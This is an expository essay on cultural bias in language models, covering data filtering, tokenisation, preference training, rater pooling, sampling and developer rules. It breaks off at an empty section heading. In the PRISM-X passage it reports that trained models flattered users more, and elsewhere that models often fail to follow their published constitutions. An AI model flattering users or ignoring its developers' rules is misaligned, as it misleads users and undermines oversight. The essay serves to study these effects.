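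Even when a language detector rarely makes mistakes, the text it labels as a rare language can be mostly in other languages. On a set of 76 widely covered languages, the detector GlotLID wrongly assigned about 0.1% of other languages' lines to a given language. At that rate, a crawl of 2.16 billion pages would yield about 2.2 million pages falsely labelled as Assamese, some 25 times the 86,000 that might really be Assamese. Real errors are less evenly spread, since a detector will confuse Assamese more often with Bengali, which uses nearly the same script, than with Swedish.

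Language detectors also affect which kinds of text a corpus includes. For many languages, the only text available for training a detector is religious, mostly translations of the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that GlotLID tends to pick out religious text from mixed web pages. It recognises a language best in the style it was trained on, so a corpus built with it will probably contain a larger share of religious text than speakers of the language actually write. A model trained on that corpus may then write grammatically but in a religious style.

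Varieties close to a dominant language are at particular risk of being mislabelled. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a program to remove stray lines of English from their dataset, but they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because the program misidentified too many lines in these languages as English. Even native speakers disagree about some boundaries. Annotators gave two different labels to 2,043 lines, and for 1,218 of these, both labels were kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. Arabic varieties shade into one another, but a corpus with one folder per language requires each text to be assigned to a single variety.

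Newer corpora have improved on this. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus for minority languages built with a version of GlotLID that has more than 2,000 language labels and is better at rejecting noise. In an audit of 653 of its languages, an average of 93% of the text was in the right language. The builders also discarded documents in which the detector found several languages, since these are often junk. But this rule can also remove writing by people who mix languages, such as Hindi and English, in one message.

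Better language detectors need more labelled text, which developers normally find with the detectors they already have. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing detectors to select pages for their volunteers, and some volunteers found hardly any documents in their language to label.

### "Quality" filters and blocklists

After sorting pages by language, developers remove those they judge bad. The best-studied early example is the filtering of C4, which Google researchers built in 2019 from one Common Crawl release and restricted to English. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which removed menus and buttons. They also deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words".

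*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what the word list had removed, using a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect estimates were rough because the model had been developed on tweets, but the nearly sevenfold difference between African American and White-aligned English is hard to attribute to noise. Many of the removed documents that mentioned gay or lesbian people weren't offensive or sexual. Filtering with such a list assumes that a word is equally offensive whoever uses it and in whatever setting.

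Other filters rank pages by how closely they resemble text that developers already consider good. The filter for GPT-3, for example, favored pages similar to Wikipedia, books and web pages with popular links. Gururangan and colleagues (*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, 2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to newspapers written by American high-school students. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. The students were all writing English in the same genre, so a filter can favor one social group over another even within a single language.

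A rule that works for English can also fail for other languages. Thai writers don't normally end sentences with a full stop, so C4's punctuation rule would delete almost everything they write. mC4, the multilingual successor to C4, omits the rule for this reason. FineWeb-2, a more recent multilingual corpus from Hugging Face, has separately tuned filter settings for more than 1,000 languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) objects that this tuning takes a great deal of computation and time, and replaces it with anomaly detection. Its program measures eight statistical features of each document, such as the number of words, and removes unusual documents.

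Anomaly detection avoids imposing English settings on 2,282 languages, but it still treats common text as good. If most of the available documents in a language are Bible chapters, it could flag a teenager's post about football as an anomaly.

### Text about a culture and text from within it

Languages differ in who wrote their web pages as well as in how many pages they have. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counted the state-media pages in FineWeb-2 and found that they make up 5.3% of the Arabic pages and 3.4% of the Turkish ones. Russian also has many state-media pages, but they are only 1.0% of its much larger total. In several languages with little text online, the outlets of one or a few governments supply between 5% and 18% of the pages. A model trained on these pages learns the language partly from official announcements, so a government that publishes a lot gains influence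 over how the model talks.

It also matters whether people are writing for their own community or describing it to outsiders. A Korean office worker might open an email with a remark about the cold and not explain the custom. A guide for foreign managers does explain it, but will probably make it sound more uniform than it is. A model could learn from the emails what people do, including when they skip the greeting, but from the guide it would learn what the writer thought foreigners should know. Guides are more likely to be in the training data, because private emails rarely reach the public web.

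Zhou and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the linguistic theory of indexicality. An index is a sign that points to something by association, as smoke points to fire. In their example, calling a fizzy drink "pop" rather than "soda" is a first-order index of coming from the Midwest. The common knowledge that Midwesterners say "pop" is a higher-order index, and someone can have that knowledge without having met a Midwesterner.

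Many research projects try to collect cultural knowledge by searching social media or asking a language model for statements of the form "In group X, people widely accept Y". Zhou and colleagues point out that such a statement exists only because somebody noticed Y and thought it worth mentioning, perhaps in a post about culture shock. A collection of these statements therefore records how the writers see group X. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such projects "can only learn stereotypes". They use the word as the linguist William Labov did, to mean a feature of language that people openly talk about, which can be true and needn't be insulting.

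This explains several weaknesses of the resulting datasets. They leave out what people don't remark on, including much of what insiders take for granted. They can also be out of date. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sports, an image that grew out of the city's immigrant, working-class and industrial past, although many residents now work in healthcare or universities. And a one-line statement can't show that a way of speaking means different things in different situations. In research that Zhou and colleagues cite, Asian American high-school students used a "foreign" style of English to accommodate their immigrant parents, and used the same style with classmates to mock it.

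Zhou and colleagues found that 14% of the papers they surveyed listed the danger of collecting stereotypes among their own limitations. If the argument is right, filtering out offensive statements wouldn't solve the problem, because the inoffensive ones come from the same source.

The argument has limits, and Zhou and colleagues concede some of them. They don't dismiss the datasets, since a stereotype often grows out of a real habit and so carries some information about it. The claim that Midwesterners say "pop", for example, is easy to check against recordings or a dialect survey, and it holds up fairly well. The argument shows that a mined statement is weak evidence about the group it describes, but the case study is theoretical and doesn't measure how often such statements are wrong.

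The argument also applies to statements about groups, which make up only a small part of a language model's training text. Most posts by Midwesterners are about other subjects, and some use the word "pop" in passing. A model trained on them can learn that "pop" tends to occur alongside other Midwestern turns of phrase, which is first-order evidence. However, web text seldom includes the writer's home town. When a user asks directly what Midwesterners are like, the text most similar to an answer is text about Midwesterners, to which the argument fully applies. Zhou and colleagues would prefer developers to adapt particular applications to a specific audience rather than collect general facts about cultures.

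### Why a model can recognise a dish in English and miss it in Arabic

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found it only partly true that a model handles Arab culture better the more Arabic text it is trained on. They collected 58,086 names of people, dishes, drinks, places, sports clubs and so on, in both Arabic and English, each associated with either Arab or Western culture. They also collected 367 passages from Arabic social media in which such a name could appear, and translated them into English.

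One test measured how often a model gives a Western name a higher probability than an Arab one in a passage where only the Arab one makes sense. For "Today's lunch is Arab, I've cooked ___", the researchers compared the probability of an Arab dish with that of many Western dishes. If a model ranked the Western dish higher in 150 of 500 comparisons, its bias score would be 30%, and the ideal is 0%. In nearly all cases the models scored better in English than in Arabic, although food and drink were difficult in both.

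In a second test, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, had to pick out the name from a complete passage. In Arabic, it found Western places 95.6% of the time and Arab places only 80.7%. In English, the figures for the same places were 99.9% and 98.6%. For women's names, the gap was 14 points in Arabic and disappeared in English. For food in Arabic, it was under one point, and for authors and drinks the model did slightly better with the Arab names. The Western advantage therefore varied by type of name and appeared mostly in Arabic text, while in English the model could usually recognise the Arab names.

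Naous and Xu then counted how often each name occurs in mC4, which they used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training corpora. Accuracy was low for names with fewer than ten occurrences, highest for those with roughly 1,000 to 100,000, and lower again for those with more than a million.

The explanation is that many Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish *makloube* also means "flipped", and one place name means "proposed". A program that counts a string of letters counts every use of the word, so a village can seem to be mentioned extremely often when it hardly ever is. On the most common place names, the 70-billion-parameter models barely reached 70% accuracy when the name had a second meaning, while most models came near 90% when it did not. Llama did best on places in the Comoros, where many names come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic.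 Western names rarely cause this problem because Arabic simply spells out their sounds, but there are exceptions such as "Yvonne", which looks like "iPhone" in Arabic letters.

Models can also confuse Arabic names with words in other languages that use the Arabic script. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Accuracy was generally lower for names whose spelling appeared more often in Persian, Urdu, Kurdish, Tajik and Pashto text.

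These results are correlations and concern the recognition of names. Naous and Xu left open why models associate Arab names with particular stereotypes or emotions. But the results make it doubtful that a shortage of Arab text explains every preference for Western names. Some of the preference comes from Arabic vocabulary, and adding more Arabic pages may not remove it, because those pages use the same word for "flipped" and for the dish. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, a review of more than 50 papers, similarly concludes that more training data is "necessary" but does not guarantee sound reasoning about local culture.

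### The tokenisation premium

The common method of building a tokeniser's vocabulary starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a sample, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages remain split into several tokens. Some scripts also start with more bytes per letter. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Hindi or Assamese letter three.

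The cost of this to a language is its tokenisation premium:

premium of language L = tokens in L ÷ tokens in English, for the same content

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, a premium of 3. A provider that charges by the token charges three times as much for the sentence in the other language. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. If the limit is 120,000, it can take in 6,000 such sentences in English but only 2,000 in the other language. It produces its answers one token at a time, so the user also waits about three times as long for an equivalent answer.

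Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared the same sentences in many languages and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Even when models process single bytes instead of learned tokens, some languages need more than four times as many bytes as others because of how their characters are encoded. Ahia and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, found that speakers of many of the 22 languages they studied paid more and got worse results.

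Later tokenisers have substantially reduced the premium for some of these languages. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice the previous size, it published sample sentences with their old and new token counts. The Gujarati sentence fell from 145 tokens to 33 and the Hindi one from 90 to 31, while the English one fell from 27 to 24. The premium therefore dropped from 5.4 to 1.4 for Gujarati and from 3.3 to 1.3 for Hindi. OpenAI kept this vocabulary for GPT-5 in 2025. One sentence per language, chosen by OpenAI itself, is only an illustration, and it reveals little about languages that aren't on the list. Still, it shows that a high premium is largely a product of design choices and that a company can remove most of it.

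A premium of 1 isn't necessarily the right target, because languages differ in how many words they need to say the same thing, and translations often run longer than their originals. The premium can also fall for a bad reason, since a tokeniser that used more tokens for English would lower every other language's premium without reducing the token count for any language.

Encoding a language in fewer tokens can make some words harder for a model to understand. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on Arab place names encoded as a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word, and better on names split into several tokens. When a place name and an ordinary word share a token, the model has only context to tell them apart. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic with an unusually large Arabic vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Models with medium-sized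 Arabic vocabularies performed best, but the models also differed in other ways, so vocabulary size may not be the only cause. A developer who enlarges the vocabulary to lower the price of processing Arabic should also check whether the model still recognises Arab names.

### English inside the model

A model consists of a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer modifies. Normally, the model converts only the final hidden state into a prediction of the next word. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's hidden state to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

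Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training corpus was about 90% English. When the model had to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the lens showed the English word "flower" in the middle layers, and the Chinese character appeared only towards the end. The researchers suggested that the middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English words than to words of other languages. They didn't conclude that the model translates everything into English.

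*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut et al., 2025) extended this to whole sentences and newer models. Words that carry much of a sentence's meaning tended to pass through English-like states, whatever the language of the prompt. The researchers also steered the models' output by altering the hidden states, which worked better with adjustments computed from English text than with ones computed from the language in use. The steering result is stronger evidence than the lens provides, because it shows that the English-like form affects the output.

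Other work suggests that English has this role because of the training corpus. Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, found that Llama 2 used English internally before producing Japanese, while models trained on large amounts of Japanese text used both languages. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. The model used much of the same processing for all three languages, though English still had some advantage as the default output language.

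These experiments don't show that a model answering in Korean thinks like an American. A flower is much the same thing in English and Chinese, so passing through a state near "flower" imposes no values. The lens can also exaggerate the role of English, because it can display only tokens in the model's vocabulary, which contains more whole words in English than in most other languages. English-like states are more worrying where English lacks a distinction that another language requires, such as the Korean levels of politeness. Experiments with words like *fleur* can't show whether a model loses such a distinction on the way and has to guess it at the end, or carries it alongside the English-like concept.

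### Nationality in the hidden states

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) looked for culture inside a model more directly in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles, all in English. Each of 45 prompts came in six versions that asked the model to write as a British or Chinese postdoc or student. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's hidden states which nationality the prompt had named. At the best layer, the probe was right 96.8% of the time, and it made no mistakes on 54 texts held back for a final test. A probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

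The British and Chinese texts were almost impossible to tell apart by their language alone. A classifier that saw only their words was right 37% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. An analysis of whole sentences found no significant difference in grammar or in the confidence of the claims. The only differences were small and appeared at the words where the probe's signal was strongest. Hedges such as "perhaps" made up 3.4% of those words in the British texts and 2.3% in the Chinese texts.

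Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised culturally different ways of writing that a reader can't see. They acknowledge that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. But the prompt named the nationality, and the hidden state of each new word depends on the whole prompt. The probe may therefore be detecting only that "Chinese postdoc" is still in the model's context, as it could if the prompt had mentioned a cat. Their controls don't exclude this simpler explanation.

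The sentence-level result may be more informative about culture. The model wrote practically the same prose whether it was told to write as a Chinese or a British academic. Research that Jackson and colleagues cite found that human authors used fewer hedges and more emphatic claims in abstracts for Chinese-language journals than for English-language ones. But those authors were writing for different journals, and a Chinese scholar writing in English for an international journal might also adopt the usual English style.

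Researchers could test whether the probe detects learned ways of writing or only a remembered label by deleting the persona from the prompt, feeding the finished text back into the model and running the probe again. If the probe still identified the nationality, the writing itself would have to contain signs of it. The failure of the word-based classifier suggests that the probe would probably fail too.

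## How ratings, written rules and sampling narrow many norms to a few

After the first stage of training, a model can continue a letter in many styles because its corpus contains many. A finished chatbot tends to write in far fewer, and much of this narrowing happens in post-training.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then, in preference training, the model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

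The scores normally follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 90% chance.

Suppose raters compare email A, which is brisk, with email B, which opens with a remark about the weather. Eighty per cent of the raters choose A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.05 in favour of A. This matches neither group's preference, since the majority's ratings alone would produce a gap of 2.2 in favour of A and the minority's alone would produce a gap of 2.2 in favour of B.

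The pooled rate would also be 0.74 if every rater mildly preferred A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the types of rater who made them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. A reward model can therefore represent a split between two communities as a mild preference that everyone shares.

Next, the developers update the language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of the standard method:

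new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table applies this formula to the two emails, assuming the model always writes one of the two.

| Strength of the push (β) | A's share if it began at 10% | A's share if it began at 50% | A's share if it began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 74% | 96% |
| 2 | 47% | 89% | 99% |
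| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

When the starting model is equally likely to write either email and training pushes it strongly towards the higher score, nearly everyone gets the brisk one, although a fifth of the raters usually preferred the other. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". If training maximises only the score, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which is why the old probability appears in the formula. But the penalty also carries over the starting model's biases. In the first row of the table, A's final share ranges from 24% to 96%, although the raters are the same in all three columns.

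Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the model's answers match the proportions implied by the reward model. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% compared with the standard method. However, matching proportions means that fewer users get the kind of email they usually prefer. The share is 80% if the model always writes A, but only about 64% if it writes A at random 74% of the time. The weather greeting comes back, but mostly in emails for people who didn't want it. To do better, the model would need some information about who is asking.

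### What a pooled score rewards

When there are more than two possible answers, pooling ratings tends to favour compromises. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer drawn at random.

Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank a brisk email first, a briefly courteous one second and one that opens with the weather last. The other 45 rank the courteous email first, the weather email second and the brisk one last. The brisk email beats each of the others 55 to 45, so its average share of the votes is 55%. The courteous email loses to the brisk one 45 to 55 but beats the weather email 100 to 0, so it averages 72.5% and gets the highest score.

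That may be a good outcome, since almost nobody would mind a briefly courteous email. Critics of the Borda count usually object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Many developers also reduce the ratings for each pair to a majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a different voting rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. The brisk email comes first under that rule, and the weather email comes last under both. The choice of rule therefore determines which email the model learns to write.

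The result can also depend on which answers are in the pool. If the pool contained nine nearly identical brisk emails instead of one, a brisk email would narrowly overtake the courteous one under the Borda count, even though no rater had changed their mind. Models do produce many near-copies of the answers they give most often, so the model that generates the candidates can affect the outcome of the vote.

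Training a model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid these problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such methods still combine conflicting judgements without any theory of "whose preferences count".

### Who the raters are

For most commercial models, the public doesn't know who the raters are. OpenAI reported that the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that most datasets of human preferences since then don't include the raters' demographics. For several open models, the rater was another language model, GPT-4.

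The number of raters and their pay vary widely. One of the best-known public datasets, from Anthropic, has about 169,000 comparisons, all in English, made by 115 people. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Kenyan raters who earned about a dollar an hour, while Meta's researchers paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour for a recent five-country dataset.

Even raters who agree can use a scale differently. Oh and colleagues cite survey research in which Chinese and Japanese respondents preferred the midpoint of a scale, while Americans gave high scores readily. Suppose two cautious raters each give answer A 55 points out of 100 and answer B 45, and a third gives A 20 and B 90. B has the higher average, 60 to 43, although two of the three raters preferred A. Asking raters only which answer is better removes this distortion, but it does not record how strongly they prefer it.

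Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how much such choices matter. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so no group had a single view for a model to learn.

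When Ali and colleagues trained models on these ratings, how the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than which group they chose. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no question. A company could therefore recruit a diverse set of raters and then lose much of the benefit through the way it records and combines their ratings.

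### Asking more people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the most ambitious attempt to document which people prefer which model answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the data in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each that approximated the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described themselves and how they wanted a model to behave, then held conversations on neutral, personal or controversial subjects they chose. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider and continued with the best one. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to the rater's profile.

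The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, since even random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings. Still, for the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

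Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. When the group was 100 randomly chosen white Americans instead of a representative 100, average satisfaction across the whole American sample was slightly higher, but non-white participants were worse off. PRISM is also skewed, because all participants spoke English and many were white, Western and educated.

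Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to try models trained on their ratings in the *PRISM-X* experiment (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each person talked to four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which: the original, one trained further on everyone's pooled ratings, one whose training also adapted it to the individual, and one given a written description of the user.

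The results suggest that pooling can work. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the personalised one 5.8 points above it. Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added about a point and a half. The version with a written description did worse than the original, partly because its answers were shorter.

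Some of the improvement is doubtful, though. Both trained versions wrote longer answers, which people tend to prefer. Both versions also flattered users more and acted more like a friend. People rewarded these habits in a session of under an hour, which doesn't mean the habits are good for them. Personalisation may also have had too little data, since the typical PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons. An average over 530 people from 52 countries can't show whether the pooled version served each culture equally well.

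### Answers that never reach the raters

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. Some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, even a perfectly representative group of raters can't teach the model that many people wanted a reply that draws on their faith.

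*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests, including some that the researchers had prepared to express opposite values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal and economic security versus self-expression. People differed widely within every country. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 models, and nearly all the answers in English leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The models' range covered only 41% of the human preference scores.

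Some difference was inevitable, because a single model can hardly vary as much as 15,000 people. It is more striking that 21 models from different developers leaned the same way. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time.

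When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, so the models could write traditional answers but rarely did so unprompted. Models trained on ordinary candidate answers barely learned to favour a given set of values, even when the candidates came from all 21 models in PRISM. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied candidates beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

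Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement about the same answers. The dataset still covers only five countries, and the method widens the choice of answers only along the differences that the model introduces when it writes them.

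### Gains that are real but uneven

Ryan and colleagues compared nine open models at different stages of post-training to see what each stage changed. One test used transcripts of a game in which players describe a secret word without saying certain related words. The model had to guess the word from conversations in American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before post-training, models did badly on all three, with a gap of around 1 percentage point between dialects. Afterwards they did better on all three, but the gap had grown to as much as 17.1 points in favour of American English.

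Most of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began, so the example answers are at least as likely a cause as the raters.

Post-training also moved the models' answers to opinion questions closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. All the base models' answers had been closer to those of Nigerian respondents than to those of Americans, and post-training reversed this for all of them.

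Other results were more encouraging. One model's developers meant the examples to be in English, but about 13% were in other languages. The model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, including English, and the small amount of multilingual data seems to have helped a lot.

A biased reward model doesn't always produce an equally biased language model. Ryan and colleagues examined a reward model that scored countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, and gave lower scores to answers claiming to come from the Middle East or Africa. The language model trained with it did not adopt this ranking, probably because questions about countries seldom came up in training. To learn how a language model behaves, researchers have to test it as well as its reward model.

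### Does sampling "softmax" culture?

Mwesigwa blames part of the flattening on how models choose words. For each next token, a model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j ÷ T)

Here z_i is the raw score of option i, the sum runs over all options, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks lower-scoring options. Mwesigwa describes softmax as amplifying likely outputs and reducing unlikely ones, and calls the cultural result "softmaxing culture".

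Suppose a model has three ways to open an email, and treat each as a single choice.

| Temperature | Straight to the request | A short courtesy | A remark on the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

At temperature 1, sampling preserves the shares the model has learned. If the remark on the season has a probability of 0.1, it will open about one email in ten. The claim that softmax exaggerates these shares is wrong if taken literally, because the raw scores aren't shares until softmax converts them.

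Low temperatures do narrow the range of conventions a model follows. At 0.5 the remark on the season almost disappears, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely option. The effect grows over a whole text. Suppose an email has ten places where the writer can follow the dominant convention, and at temperature 1 the model does so with probability 0.9 each time, independently. About 35% of emails then follow the convention throughout, compared with about 88% at temperature 0.5.

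Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that more randomness did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers. If preference training has given the brisk email a 99.5% share, sampling at temperature 1 reproduces that share. A temperature of 5 would bring it back to 74% if the email were a single choice. But models apply the temperature to every token, including those where only one spelling is right, so the result would be gibberish.

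Mwesigwa argues more convincingly in the same passage that people confuse what is statistically probable with what is socially appropriate. The seasonal remark may be exactly right for the department head in Seoul even if it suits few other emails.

### Rules written by developers

Developers also steer models with written principles. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. Writing the principles down makes the standard easier to inspect.

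Anthropic's first published constitution for Claude, from 2023, included principles favoring the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. The concern was reasonable, but these principles treated most of humanity as one audience and left the model to predict what that audience would find offensive. The much longer constitution of January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. The constitution also warns against flattening the world's diversity.

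The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to assume an objective point of view by default and to describe significant views fairly. On most moral questions, models should explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but they should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Anthropic also rejects false balance where the evidence is clear.

The two documents differ more in tone than in substance. OpenAI speaks of objectivity, which is open to the usual objection that no one can judge from outside every point of view. Anthropic's comparison with public offices is more modest, since judges and civil servants are supposed to be fair within a system they didn't choose. But a judge applies the law of a particular country, and a chatbot with users everywhere has no equivalent body of law to apply.

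Rules about contested questions also do little about differences in manner, such as how to open an email. Anthropic's even-handedness test, published in November 2025, compared how Claude handled matching requests from opposite political sides and focused on US politics.

Models don't always follow the rules, either. *SpecEval* (2025) turned developers' published guidelines into test cases and had language models judge the answers. Anthropic's models adhered best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on the constitution then in force. That model is old, and the figure covers the whole document, so it is weak evidence about cultural behaviour. The judging models may also share the tested model's assumptions and so mistake a one-sided answer for a balanced one. Murray-Rust and colleagues, citing a 2026 audit, write that models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

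### Neutrality by government order

Governments have started to write rules of their own. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them.

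The order responds to a reasonable complaint. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, which almost anyone would consider a mistake. It also lets companies comply partly by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications, which would help people of any politics see what a developer intended.

The order's definition of neutrality is weak, though, because developers can't follow the order without taking its side on a disputed question. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideological dogma, and Americans disagree about whether that is a dogma or a matter of basic fairness. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services don't claim to be neutral and require content to uphold "core socialist values".

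The American neutrality principle is also aimed at what developers do on purpose, while most of the narrowing that researchers have measured is unintended. Suppose an agency's chatbot treats every applicant as having a first name and a surname, which confuses Indonesians who have only one name. The ban on intentional ideological judgements would not cover this error, because it was unintended.

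## Comparing models with national surveys, and steering them by prompt

Researchers can't tell whose opinions a model will express just from knowing who rated its answers, so they often give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. They most often use the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project that asks representative samples of adults about religion, family, work, politics and trust in others. The model gets the same questions and answer options, and the researchers work out which countries' answers are most similar to its own. They can then repeat the survey in another language, or name a country in the prompt, to see whether the model's answers change.

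### Turning answers into a distance

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each option and the share of a country's respondents who chose it. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between these two distributions, averaged over the questions.

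If P is the country's distribution, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two, the distance is:

distance = √( ½ Σ P_i log₂(P_i ÷ M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log₂(Q_i ÷ M_i) )

The sums run over the answer options. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Suppose a country splits 70/30 on a question and the model splits 95/5. M is then 82.5/17.5, and the two sums are about 0.067 and 0.103. Their average is about 0.085, and its square root gives a distance of about 0.29, so the similarity is about 0.71.

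A model that split 36/64 would also be about 0.29 away from this country. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that exaggerates the majority view (95/5) from one that favors the minority view (36/64). The measure also treats a country as a single respondent with a spread of opinions, which is the usual problem with using nationality as a proxy for culture.

### The first comparisons

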